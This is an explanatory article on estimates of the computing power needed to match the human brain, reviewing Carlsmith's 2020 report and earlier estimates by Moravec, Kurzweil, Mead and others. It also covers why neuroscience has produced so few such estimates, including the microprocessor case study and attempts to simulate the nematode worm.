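# Estimates of the Computing Power Needed to Match the Human Brain, and Why Most Are Informal

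## What it means to match the brain in computing power

Estimates of the human brain's computing power describe how fast a computer would need to be to do what a brain does, usually in arithmetic operations per second. Most of the people who make them are roboticists, futurists, philosophers and small organisations interested in the future of AI. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page by one of these organisations, AI Impacts, collects estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second.

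### Operations per second

The usual unit of computing power is the FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers. A computer stores each of these numbers in a form like scientific notation, as some significant digits multiplied by another number raised to a power. Some authors write FLOPS instead of FLOP/s.

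In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared the brain with two machines of the time. A V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, built under a programme that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

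The number 10^14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros, or a hundred trillion. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, or one order of magnitude, so numbers with similar exponents can differ greatly. For example, reaching 10^15 FLOP/s takes ten V100s, while reaching 10^17 takes a thousand.

These estimates give the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to get the same results as the brain, however the brain gets them. Using this unit does not imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.

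### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signals away. The cell keeps different concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions inside and outside its membrane, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon.

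The axon splits at its end into many branches, which meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely to spike. Modellers often represent the expected size of this effect with a single number, the synaptic weight. The weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and much of what neuroscientists call learning consists of these changes. Neurons also signal in other ways, such as through molecules that diffuse widely between cells, and some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, called glia, may take part too.

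Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". Most people who have made estimates count this event or something close to it. If a neuron's axon leads to a thousand synapses, one spike from that neuron produces a thousand spikes through synapses. The total per second therefore depends on the number of synapses and the firing rate (the average number of spikes a neuron sends per second), which AI Impacts puts at roughly 0.1 to 2.

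The standard figure for the number of neurons is 86 billion, which many authors round up to 10^11. It comes from four male brains in which Azevedo and colleagues counted the neurons in 2009. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample puts the average for men somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, so the two ranges meet only at 73 billion. Lent (2025), whose group made the count of women's brains, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, though he too recommended using it with caution. The disagreement matters little for estimates of computing power, because the extremes differ by a factor of about 1.6, while those estimates differ by factors of ten and more.

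Synapses are harder to count. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 by extrapolating from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where published counts suggest about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. The neocortex takes up around 80% of the brain's volume but uses about 44% of its energy. The whole brain therefore has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapse numbers are proportional to volume, and about 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use. Multiplying 1.4 × 10^14 by each factor gives the two ends of the range. AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurement of synaptic density outside the cerebral cortex and had not checked the counts it started from, so the range is narrower than the evidence warrants. Carlsmith uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15.

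Neurons have an average of two or three thousand synapses each, but few neurons are anywhere near that average. The most numerous kind, the granule cells of the cerebellum at the back of the brain, have only a few each. A Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000.

### Why forecasters want the number

Computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Anyone who knows how much computing power it takes to match the brain can extend the price trend to estimate when a machine that fast will be affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of this kind. Open Philanthropy similarly wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do the things people do, because the answer affected which grants to make.

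A fast computer also needs the right software, which may be very hard to create, as Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised. In machine learning, engineers mostly produce software by training, which means running a system on data an enormous number of times and adjusting it along the way. Running compute is the number of operations per second that a finished system needs, while training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. ResNet-152, a program that recognises objects in photographs, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times more. Estimates based on the brain are about running compute. Somebody could have a computer fast enough to run a system as capable as a brain but nowhere near enough computing power or data to train one.

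Besides processing speed, a computer needs enough memory to store the information it works on and enough bandwidth to move that information where it is needed in time, or its arithmetic units sit idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, ahead of raw processing power. Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and other resources are adequate, without much overhead, and estimates only the FLOP/s. That is a reasonable way to isolate one quantity, but a machine whose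 advertised speed meets one of his figures may still lack the memory or bandwidth to match the brain.

### Which tasks, and what is left out

Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. One example is reading an English description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. Another is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as the average referee's. He then looks for a number of FLOP/s with which a computer could perform any task the human brain can perform.

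"Any task" refers to each task separately, so F need not be enough for a single machine that combines one brain's superb physics with another's superb novel writing. Carlsmith also treats human brains as roughly interchangeable. Their sizes vary as much as twofold, but that difference is small at this level of precision.

Because only inputs and outputs count, the fact that a computer performed every task would not settle whether it was conscious, had interests that matter morally, or was the same person as a particular human whose brain it resembled. Many tasks also need hands or eyes, or depend on information that the nervous system processes outside the skull. For those tasks, F covers only the brain's share of the work.

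The estimates also rest on the large assumption that an ordinary, non-quantum computer can do these tasks at all if it is powerful enough. Most scientists accept this, but philosophers and physicists including J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose have argued against it in different ways. If the assumption is false, there is no such amount of computing power to estimate.

### The bridge and the bricks

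Suppose a town wants to build a second bridge across its river and wonders whether it has enough bricks. If the existing bridge is made of brick, someone can count the bricks. If it is made of steel, an engineer can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Suppose the answer is 100,000. The town now knows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it doesn't know the minimum. A better design might need half as many, and studying the existing bridge can't rule that out.

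This is Carlsmith's analogy, and the brain is the old bridge. A sound argument from how the brain works shows that some number of FLOP/s is enough, and so that the minimum is no higher. How much lower it might be is a separate matter. (The computer scientist Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. If so, the gap would be small. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.)

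A forecaster who wants to say that AI cannot match people before a certain date needs an estimate of the minimum computing power required, since an amount that is enough may be more than is needed. An estimate of enough computing power supports a weaker claim, that after a certain date a lack of processing speed can't be the reason AI hasn't matched people.

The word "equivalent" causes a different problem. If the old bridge is steel, the number of bricks equivalent to it depends on what the comparison is for. A brick bridge that carries the same traffic would need a different number of bricks from one that copies the same arches and girders.

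### Four ways to be equivalent to a brain

When Carlsmith started his project, he thought phrases like "the brain's FLOP/s" might have an agreed meaning that he hadn't come across. He came to doubt that they did, and sorted the possible meanings into four groups.

The first definition is the least computing power that could perform the brain's tasks by any method. This definition is simple and concerns performance directly, but finding that minimum would require knowing how efficient an algorithm can be in principle. Studying brains or existing AI systems gives only indirect evidence about that.

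One can instead require the system to resemble the brain internally. Neuroscience then bears much more directly on the answer, but someone has to decide how much resemblance to require. Copying every molecule is presumably more than anyone needs. At the other extreme, requiring only that the system divide its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, would let each half work in some hyper-efficient way that no brain uses. Carlsmith found no principled place to stop in between. The same problem arises with the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Running the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way the 6502 does it" could mean reproducing each transistor, the logic gates made from transistors, or only the larger circuits made from gates. Each choice gives a different number of FLOP/s. Counting the FLOP/s needed to reproduce every transistor would also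 overstate the capacity of a V100, giving far more than the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip actually performs.

For forecasting, what could exist in principle may matter less than what people can actually find or build. Carlsmith calls restrictions to such systems findability constraints. Under these constraints, the estimate might be the FLOP/s used by the first human-built system that performs the tasks, or by a system that a search process resembling evolution would find. He prefers the first definition because it is the most relevant to when such systems will arrive. But the answer then depends on what various research programmes and training methods can produce, and with how much data, which neuroscientists do not study.

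The fourth group consists of other analogies with the way people rate computers. One is to count the operations the brain performs per second, but "operation" has no fixed meaning. Ion channels in the brain open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, and anyone who counts one and not the other needs to justify the choice. Carlsmith sees more promise in finding the fewest FLOP/s that could replace the brain on any useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could make it do. This gives the right answer for a V100, because no programmer can get more than 10^14 FLOP/s out of it. For a brain, it is unclear what counts as programming. Talking to someone and teaching them surely counts, while rebuilding the tissue into a different device surely doesn't. Directly adjusting synapses is somewhere in between, and Carlsmith did not try to draw the line.

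He considers none of the four obviously correct, so he asks the looser question of how much computing power would be enough. Other authors often do not say which one they mean. Two estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude without contradicting each other if one is for a detailed copy of the brain and the other is for a machine that does the same work.

### Performance and emulation

A detailed copy of that kind is an emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's own internal processes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take this definition from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and contrast an emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The language model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But when asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because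 a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Matching task performance is a different goal. The diary model would not achieve it, since it is likely to fail in situations unlike those in its training text. But a system that did achieve it would not need anyone's memories or parts that correspond to neurons. For example, a person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a great many spikes. A computer gets the same product with one FLOP, while an emulation of that person would have to simulate the spikes.

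## Who has made the estimates, and in what sense they are informal

Few people who have estimated the computing power needed for either goal did so as part of academic research on the question. Carlsmith reviewed the literature in 2020 and called direct attempts in mainstream academic work "comparatively rare", adding that his own report did not change that. Many of the estimates he found were informal, often with little attempt to justify the methods or background assumptions.

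Carlsmith started his review from two existing lists, one by Sandberg and Bostrom and the other in a 2012 paper by Nuno Martins and colleagues, and added other estimates he came across, so the review was not a systematic count. He left out research that bears on the question only indirectly. Both lists come from works that also contain their own estimates, so the people who make these estimates have also kept most of the record of them.

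### Four tests of informality

The words "informal" and "amateur" can cover several different complaints about an estimate. These may concern the author's professional expertise in a field the estimate depends on, the place of publication (a journal, a book, an organisation's website or a personal blog), the lack of outside review, or how fully the author explains the method, defends the assumptions and admits what the calculation leaves out. Review is separate from the place of publication because specialists can check a web page before it goes up, while a paragraph in a book may be printed without such a check.

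Justification is the only test that bears directly on whether a figure is right. The others give indirect evidence, since a trained author is less likely to get a basic fact about neurons wrong and a reviewer may catch a mistake. A reader who can follow the whole argument doesn't have to rely on either.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led large brain-simulation projects, has said that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Few people are better qualified to make such an estimate, but it is still informal because the 2018 video in which Carlsmith found it gives readers very little to check. About a minute later in the video, Markram discussed what may have been a lower estimate, but the picture was too blurry for Carlsmith to read the numbers.

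### The authors and their estimates

Some of the estimates come from experts, including Carver Mead and Rahul Sarpeshkar. Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, pioneered neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the behaviour of neurons. He published an estimate in 1990 in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal. Sarpeshkar, who took his doctorate under Mead, included one in a 2010 textbook on low-power bioelectronics. Anyone who designs such chips has a professional reason to ask how much computing a neuron does and how much energy that takes.

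Several other authors were experts in computing, though not in neuroscience. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the earliest electronic computers, compared computers with the brain in lectures he left unfinished at his death. Yale University Press published the lectures in 1958. Moravec's best-known estimate, based on the retina, was close to his own work on robot vision. Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, published his estimate in 1989 in the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, worked out his estimate in a long post on his own blog in 2015.

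Several of these people have worked in nanotechnology, including Merkle, who took it up later. Eric Drexler, who did much to found the field, compared the brain with AI systems in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnologist, was one of Martins's co-authors on the 2012 paper, which appeared in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*.

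Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their 2008 report at the same Oxford institute. Bostrom is a philosopher, but Sandberg has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Kurzweil, an inventor before he was a futurist, presented his estimates in popular books in 1999 and 2005. The other two estimates in the table below are from AI Impacts and Carlsmith.

The figures are in each author's own units. Carlsmith did not investigate how calculations, bits and other units convert into FLOP/s, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

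| Estimate | Author's field | Place of publication | Outside review | Justification | Figure per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | Mathematics, computing | University press book | Publisher only | Short calculation | 10^11 bits |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | Robotics | Books | Publisher only | A chapter | 10^14 calculations |
| Merkle, 1989 | Computer science | Newsletter | None known | Short article, three methods | 10^12 to 10^16 operations |
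| Mead, 1990 | Electrical engineering | Journal | Peer review | Three sentences | 10^16 operations |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Invention, futurism | Popular books | Publisher only | Several calculations | 10^14 to 10^19 calculations |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Computational neuroscience, philosophy | Institute report | Workshop discussion | Separate figures for each level of detail | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP for the levels workshop participants favoured |
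| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | Electrical engineering | Textbook | Publisher only | Allows for synapses, learning and firing | At least 6 × 10^16 FLOP |
| Martins and colleagues, 2012 | Neural modelling, nanotechnology | Journal | Peer review | Calculation by neuron type and brain region | 5.5 × 10^16 bits |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Philosophy, economics, human ecology (lead researcher) | Own website | None known | Short calculation, key assumption not investigated | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP |
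| Dettmers, 2015 | Machine learning | Personal blog | None known | Long step-by-step argument | 10^21 FLOP |
| Drexler, 2019 | Engineering, nanotechnology | Institute report | None known | Comparisons with several AI systems | Under 10^15 FLOP |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Philosophy | Funder's website | Invited readers | Long report, four methods | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP |

Nobody in the table made a career in experimental neuroscience. By that standard, "amateur" fits nearly all of them, though it fits Kurzweil and Carlsmith better than Mead or Sandberg. But no single profession covers the whole question. An estimate also depends on how efficiently computers can carry out a task, and sometimes on the physics of energy and information, and an experimental neuroscientist would be an outsider on those parts.

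Two of the twelve estimates appeared in peer-reviewed journals. In one of them, Mead wrote that the brain has about 10^16 synapses, that each receives a nerve pulse about ten times a second, and that the brain therefore performs about 10^16 operations per second. But multiplying the first two numbers gives 10^17. Carlsmith noticed the discrepancy and could not tell which number was wrong. The figure was an aside in a paper about electronics, so the journal's reviewers may have had little reason to check it.

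Martins and colleagues made the estimate part of their paper's main work. They added up the activity of different kinds of neuron in different regions and gave a margin of error, 5.52 ± 1.13 × 10^16 bits per second. Their method is far more careful than those behind most other estimates. However, the margin reflects uncertainty about the inputs and doesn't cover how many FLOP/s are needed to match each bit per second.

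Many authors say much less. In 1996, before his paper with Martins, Freitas published an estimate with a two-sentence argument. He multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 firings per second to get 10^14 bits per second, then divided by the 64-bit word length of a supercomputer to get about 10^12 FLOP/s. He called this "a fair estimate" but didn't explain why one bit per firing, or one FLOP per 64 bits, should be enough.

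Long estimates can be careless too. Dettmers follows a signal from one neuron to the next, compares each step with part of an artificial neural network, and says which biological processes he has left out. He chose his model of the neuron mainly because its resemblance to deep learning made the comparison easier. He also gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, or little more than a hundred per neuron. A few lines later, he gives the average neuron 25,000 synapses in the cerebellum and 5,000 to 15,000 in the cerebrum, which would imply more than a hundred times his total. He also overlooks the cerebellum's granule cells, which have only a few synapses each. Dettmers thought Purkinje cells were the best guide to the brain's complexity, so the mistake may not affect his final figure, but an outside reader would probably have asked him to resolve it.

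Carlsmith thought the figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's report were very rough, and one of them, 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, seemed to him inconsistent with the method used elsewhere in the same chart. AI Impacts reprints the report's list of older estimates but warns that it has not reviewed them and that some do not look credible even at first sight. Its own calculation assumes that brains and computers have similar ratios of communication to arithmetic, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar they are.

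### How Carlsmith's report was made

The most thorough of these studies began with a suggestion from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei proposed arguments based on the brain's mechanisms and on AI systems that do the work of one part of the brain. The project later broadened considerably, and Carlsmith says that the conclusions are his own and not necessarily Amodei's.

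Carlsmith says he is not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics, so he consulted more than 30 specialists. His acknowledgements list 25 outside experts under neuroscience and eight under other fields, including physics and computing. Two of them, Sandberg and Drexler, had published estimates of their own. Carlsmith chose FLOP/s as his measure mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed figures in that unit for a separate study of when people might be able to train various AI systems.

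Open Philanthropy published summaries of many of the conversations, with the experts' approval. *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording*, for example, covers a September 2019 discussion with a University of Pennsylvania professor about different ways of basing estimates on the brain. *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* covers a discussion later that month with a computer scientist at Maynooth University about the computing power needed to model particular processes. Readers can check Carlsmith's account of an expert's opinion against these summaries.

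Specialists also read drafts. Seven people commented on all or part of an early version, and six neuroscientists, whom Carlsmith does not name, read or commented on a later one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson*, the early readers included Larson, a co-founder of OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm. He was a skeptical reader, since he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes to simplify the brain's biology. Adam Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, also read a draft, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*. He was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, so he was not entirely an outsider.

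This process supplied much of what a journal would, including expert readers, detailed sourcing and a plain account of the limitations. Open Philanthropy also published notes of Carlsmith's conversations with specialists, which journals rarely do. But no independent editor could send the report back or refuse to publish it. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work, employed Carlsmith and published the result. Readers also cannot see what the six unnamed neuroscientists objected to, or how Carlsmith responded.

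Carlsmith's choice of experts matters more. He made no rigorous attempt to find a representative sample. Who took part depended on expertise, willingness to talk, recommendations from other interviewees and sometimes connections to his professional circles. He thinks these influences plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower FLOP/s requirements. He relies partly on expert opinion in judging 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, so the sample may have lowered his estimates. He suggested collecting more standardised and representative data on expert opinion.

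He relied on judgement in other ways that a journal might have questioned. He gave weight to experts' intuitions, accepted some factual claims without checking them, drew on unpublished papers and did not review every relevant topic comprehensively. His probabilities were still changing late in the project. He says all of this in the report, which makes it easier to assess.

### The organisations, and work since 2020

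Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts and leads its research. Its contributors page lists her background as philosophy, economics and human ecology. AI Impacts is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), she told her interviewer, Filan, that the group breaks large questions about the future of AI into smaller ones it can answer. One of these was whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's. Staff kept a spreadsheet of possible projects, scored them and argued about the ones they disagreed on.

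That helps explain how a question can get a useful page and then little further attention. AI Impacts says it has not investigated the brain's performance in FLOP/s in detail, or substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. It has stayed active on other subjects. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), posted on its blog in October 2025, is about its survey of experts on progress in AI.

Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, still hosts Carlsmith's report, with a note that some of the content may be out of date. The Future of Humanity Institute, which published both Sandberg and Bostrom's report and Drexler's, closed in April 2024.

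People also propose and dispute estimates on online forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers can examine a post closely and may correct a mistake within hours. But nobody has to review a post before it appears, and its author doesn't have to answer objections.

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues extended an earlier method of counting operations to whole mouse and human brains. Their subject is emulation, so their report is more a successor to Sandberg and Bostrom's than to Carlsmith's. They consider the computing power needed to run a model, but not what it would take to fit the model to experimental data.

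*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), a preprint about a brain-inspired computing design, also puts the human brain, as modelled by that design, at between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A second method, which the paper describes as equivalent, gives 6.24 × 10^18, more than three times the top of that range and over 70 times the bottom. The calculation is one application of the proposed design, and the gap between the two results is a reason not to give either much weight.

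No newer study of comparable breadth seems to have replaced Carlsmith's. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, starts from his estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second from earlier publications, including Sandberg and Bostrom's. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) bases the number of possible digital minds on how much computing power each one needs, and it also uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s as the benchmark for a human brain.

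## Why few researchers have studied the question directly

Recent papers probably reuse Carlsmith's figure because there are few others. The difficulties of producing a new estimate are well documented, but there is little direct evidence that they deter researchers, so most explanations for the shortage are inferred from those difficulties.

### What neuroscientists want to know

Carlsmith distinguishes the question of how to do neuroscience from the question of how to bet now on where neuroscience will end up. He thinks the first matters more to neuroscientists, but his report is about the second. A neuroscientist who isn't sure whether some process inside a synapse matters can design an experiment or leave the question open for decades, while a funder choosing grants this year has to guess the answer.

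He doesn't use this distinction to explain the lack of estimates, but it suggests an explanation. A total in FLOP/s for the whole brain would not explain how a particular circuit works, and ordinary experiments don't depend on it. The researchers who need to think about computing power are mostly those who build large brain models, and there are few of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Adding people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software probably brings the total to no more than 5,000. Even these researchers usually want to know how much computing power a specific model needs, not how much is enough for the brain's tasks.

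Lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, however. Many neuroscientists were willing to discuss the question when Carlsmith asked.

### Measurements nobody can make

One way to find out how much computing a neuron does would be to send known patterns of spikes to all of its synapses, record its response, and look for the model that predicts the results with the least computation. Nobody can do this because, as Carlsmith reported in 2020, neuroscientists can neither record from nor stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, said there was no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns a pattern of inputs into an output. In tissue kept alive in a dish, experimenters can activate individual synaptic sites one after another by releasing a neurotransmitter at each, but the results may not hold in a living brain.

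Detailed models also need measurements of ion channels. Another of Carlsmith's experts, Shaul Druckmann, said that a neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types, and that the technology for measuring the relevant properties had improved very little in 20 years. Even basic figures can be unreliable. Scientists widely accepted that the brain has ten glial cells for every neuron until better counts put the ratio at about one to one.

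According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can now image the activity of about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, and the rate at which recordings capture data has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Recordings alone often can't determine a model's settings either, because several different settings can fit the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

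Researchers also mostly don't know what circuits do outside the parts of the nervous system closest to the senses and muscles. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that you have to know what a circuit is doing to know which of its details matter. If researchers don't know a circuit's task, they can't test whether a simplified model of the circuit still performs it.

These gaps are a good reason not to publish a precise figure, but less of a reason to avoid publishing a range, which can be wide enough to reflect poor data.

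### A microprocessor as a test case

Better instruments might not be enough either. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in Carlsmith's *Donkey Kong* example. They could compare each method's results with what engineers already know about the chip.

An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. This gave Jonas and Kording a simulation in which they could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

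First they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of addition, that one game needed and another didn't, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

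They then counted each switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in real brains, though on the chip these were by-products of the computation. They also used a statistical method to infer which parts of the chip influenced which others. It identified some connections correctly but missed others. Another method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but the patterns did not explain how the chip carries out instructions.

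The methods found real structure in the chip, but they did not give Jonas and Kording anything like the account of a processor that an engineering student learns. They warned against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain. They had also used the methods in a fairly simple way, and the games were only starting up, so the data left out much of what the chip can do. If they had been able to make the chip repeat a single calculation, they might have learned more by disabling transistors. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because it is very hard to find a behaviour that uses only one of the brain's functions.

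The simulation itself worked perfectly. Its builders could copy the chip from its wiring because they already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, which neuroscientists don't know for neurons. As with the V100, copying every transistor takes far more computing power than the chip provides. Carlsmith describes a transistor-level simulation of the 6502 that ran a thousand times slower than the original on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster, which suggests that it needed about a million times as many clock cycles. Someone who could copy a brain without understanding it might similarly overestimate the computing power needed to match it.

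The study came out after most of the published estimates, so it can't explain why there were so few before 2017. It does suggest that more data alone wouldn't have settled the question.

### The worm that nobody has fully simulated

A complete working model of a simple animal's nervous system would help researchers learn how much detail a simulation needs. They could remove details from the model until it stopped behaving like the animal. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm recommended roughly this approach to Carlsmith. The obvious candidate is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Its usual laboratory form has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But Larson said that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system.

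The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or how quickly one affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only a few of the worm's ion channels have been measured electrically, so modellers borrow values from other species. Recordings of activity cover about half the neurons. When one group activated neurons individually and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, signals often did not travel as the map predicted, because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses. None of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, one of the main kinds of molecule that carry these signals.

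David Dalrymple, who started a worm project called Nemaload and later advised Carlsmith, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He later abandoned the project, and the problem was still open in 2025, according to the Asterisk magazine article *we can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025).

Researchers have made some progress in simulating the worm. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body that zigzags towards an attractive chemical. ccli, who worked with the worms as a graduate student, objects in *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025) that the model can't do anything else and doesn't learn. OpenWorm reports that its model has all 302 neurons and matches the speed, wavelength and frequency of real worms' movements to within 15%, in simulations 15 milliseconds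 long. The project plans eventually to simulate all 959 of the adult's cells, but it still lists 83 issues to fix in the core of the program.

Even realistic movement doesn't prove that a model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the model's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but they pointed out that the result was biologically meaningless. A convincing test of a worm model would have to compare its internal activity with a real worm's and check that both respond in the same way to interference.

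A shortage of data is the main obstacle to the worm simulations. Computing power is not an obstacle, since Zanichelli and colleagues say that ordinary consumer hardware can run them. For larger simulations, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists incomplete biological knowledge as a central barrier, alongside hardware problems such as memory and energy use.

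The lack of a working simulation of the worm may be due as much to how little organised effort has gone into the problem as to nervous systems being hard to simplify. The data come from many laboratories in different formats, and in 2021 Larson was still calling for a single institute to bring the necessary specialists together. Even a successful simulation would be an imperfect guide to the human brain, because many of the worm's neurons use graded changes in voltage instead of spikes.

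### Opposite assumptions about simplicity

Experts can agree about the available evidence and still disagree about the computing power required. Carlsmith got the impression that much depends on their default assumptions. Some start from simple models that have had some success and would add detail only for a strong reason. Others start from the brain's full biological complexity and would simplify only if someone had shown that the simpler version keeps everything that matters. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Markus Meister as an example of the first group and Larson of the second. Until the question is settled, Larson would start from the most conservative estimates, which are the highest.

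Carlsmith thinks there is strong evidence that the chemicals neurons release into the space around them affect the brain's performance of tasks. Someone who assumes simple models are enough can accept this and still argue that including the chemicals should take little extra computing power, because they spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. Those who assume the brain's complexity matters can answer that nobody has shown how much of the chemistry a model can safely leave out. Carlsmith warns that anyone who starts with a strong default and demands proof against it is unlikely to get that proof.

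Disagreement over basic assumptions could discourage publication, since referees who start from the opposite assumption to an author's might reject any figure the author proposes. This is a guess about how referees would behave, and disagreement often encourages research instead.

### Few forecasters and little money

Forecasters had a clearer reason than neuroscientists to want an answer, but there were very few of them. Grace discussed this shortage in *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. AI Impacts was then about three years old and had about two full-time-equivalent staff to cover its long list of questions. Grace liked to compare AI forecasting with climate forecasting, which had attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in research funding.

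The interview came with an advertisement for jobs at AI Impacts, so Grace had some reason to emphasise how neglected the field was. A shortage of forecasters also doesn't explain why neuroscience, a much larger field, produced so few estimates. Money became less of an obstacle once Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for Carlsmith's report, though other funders may have been less interested in paying for a second long study when they could cite the first.

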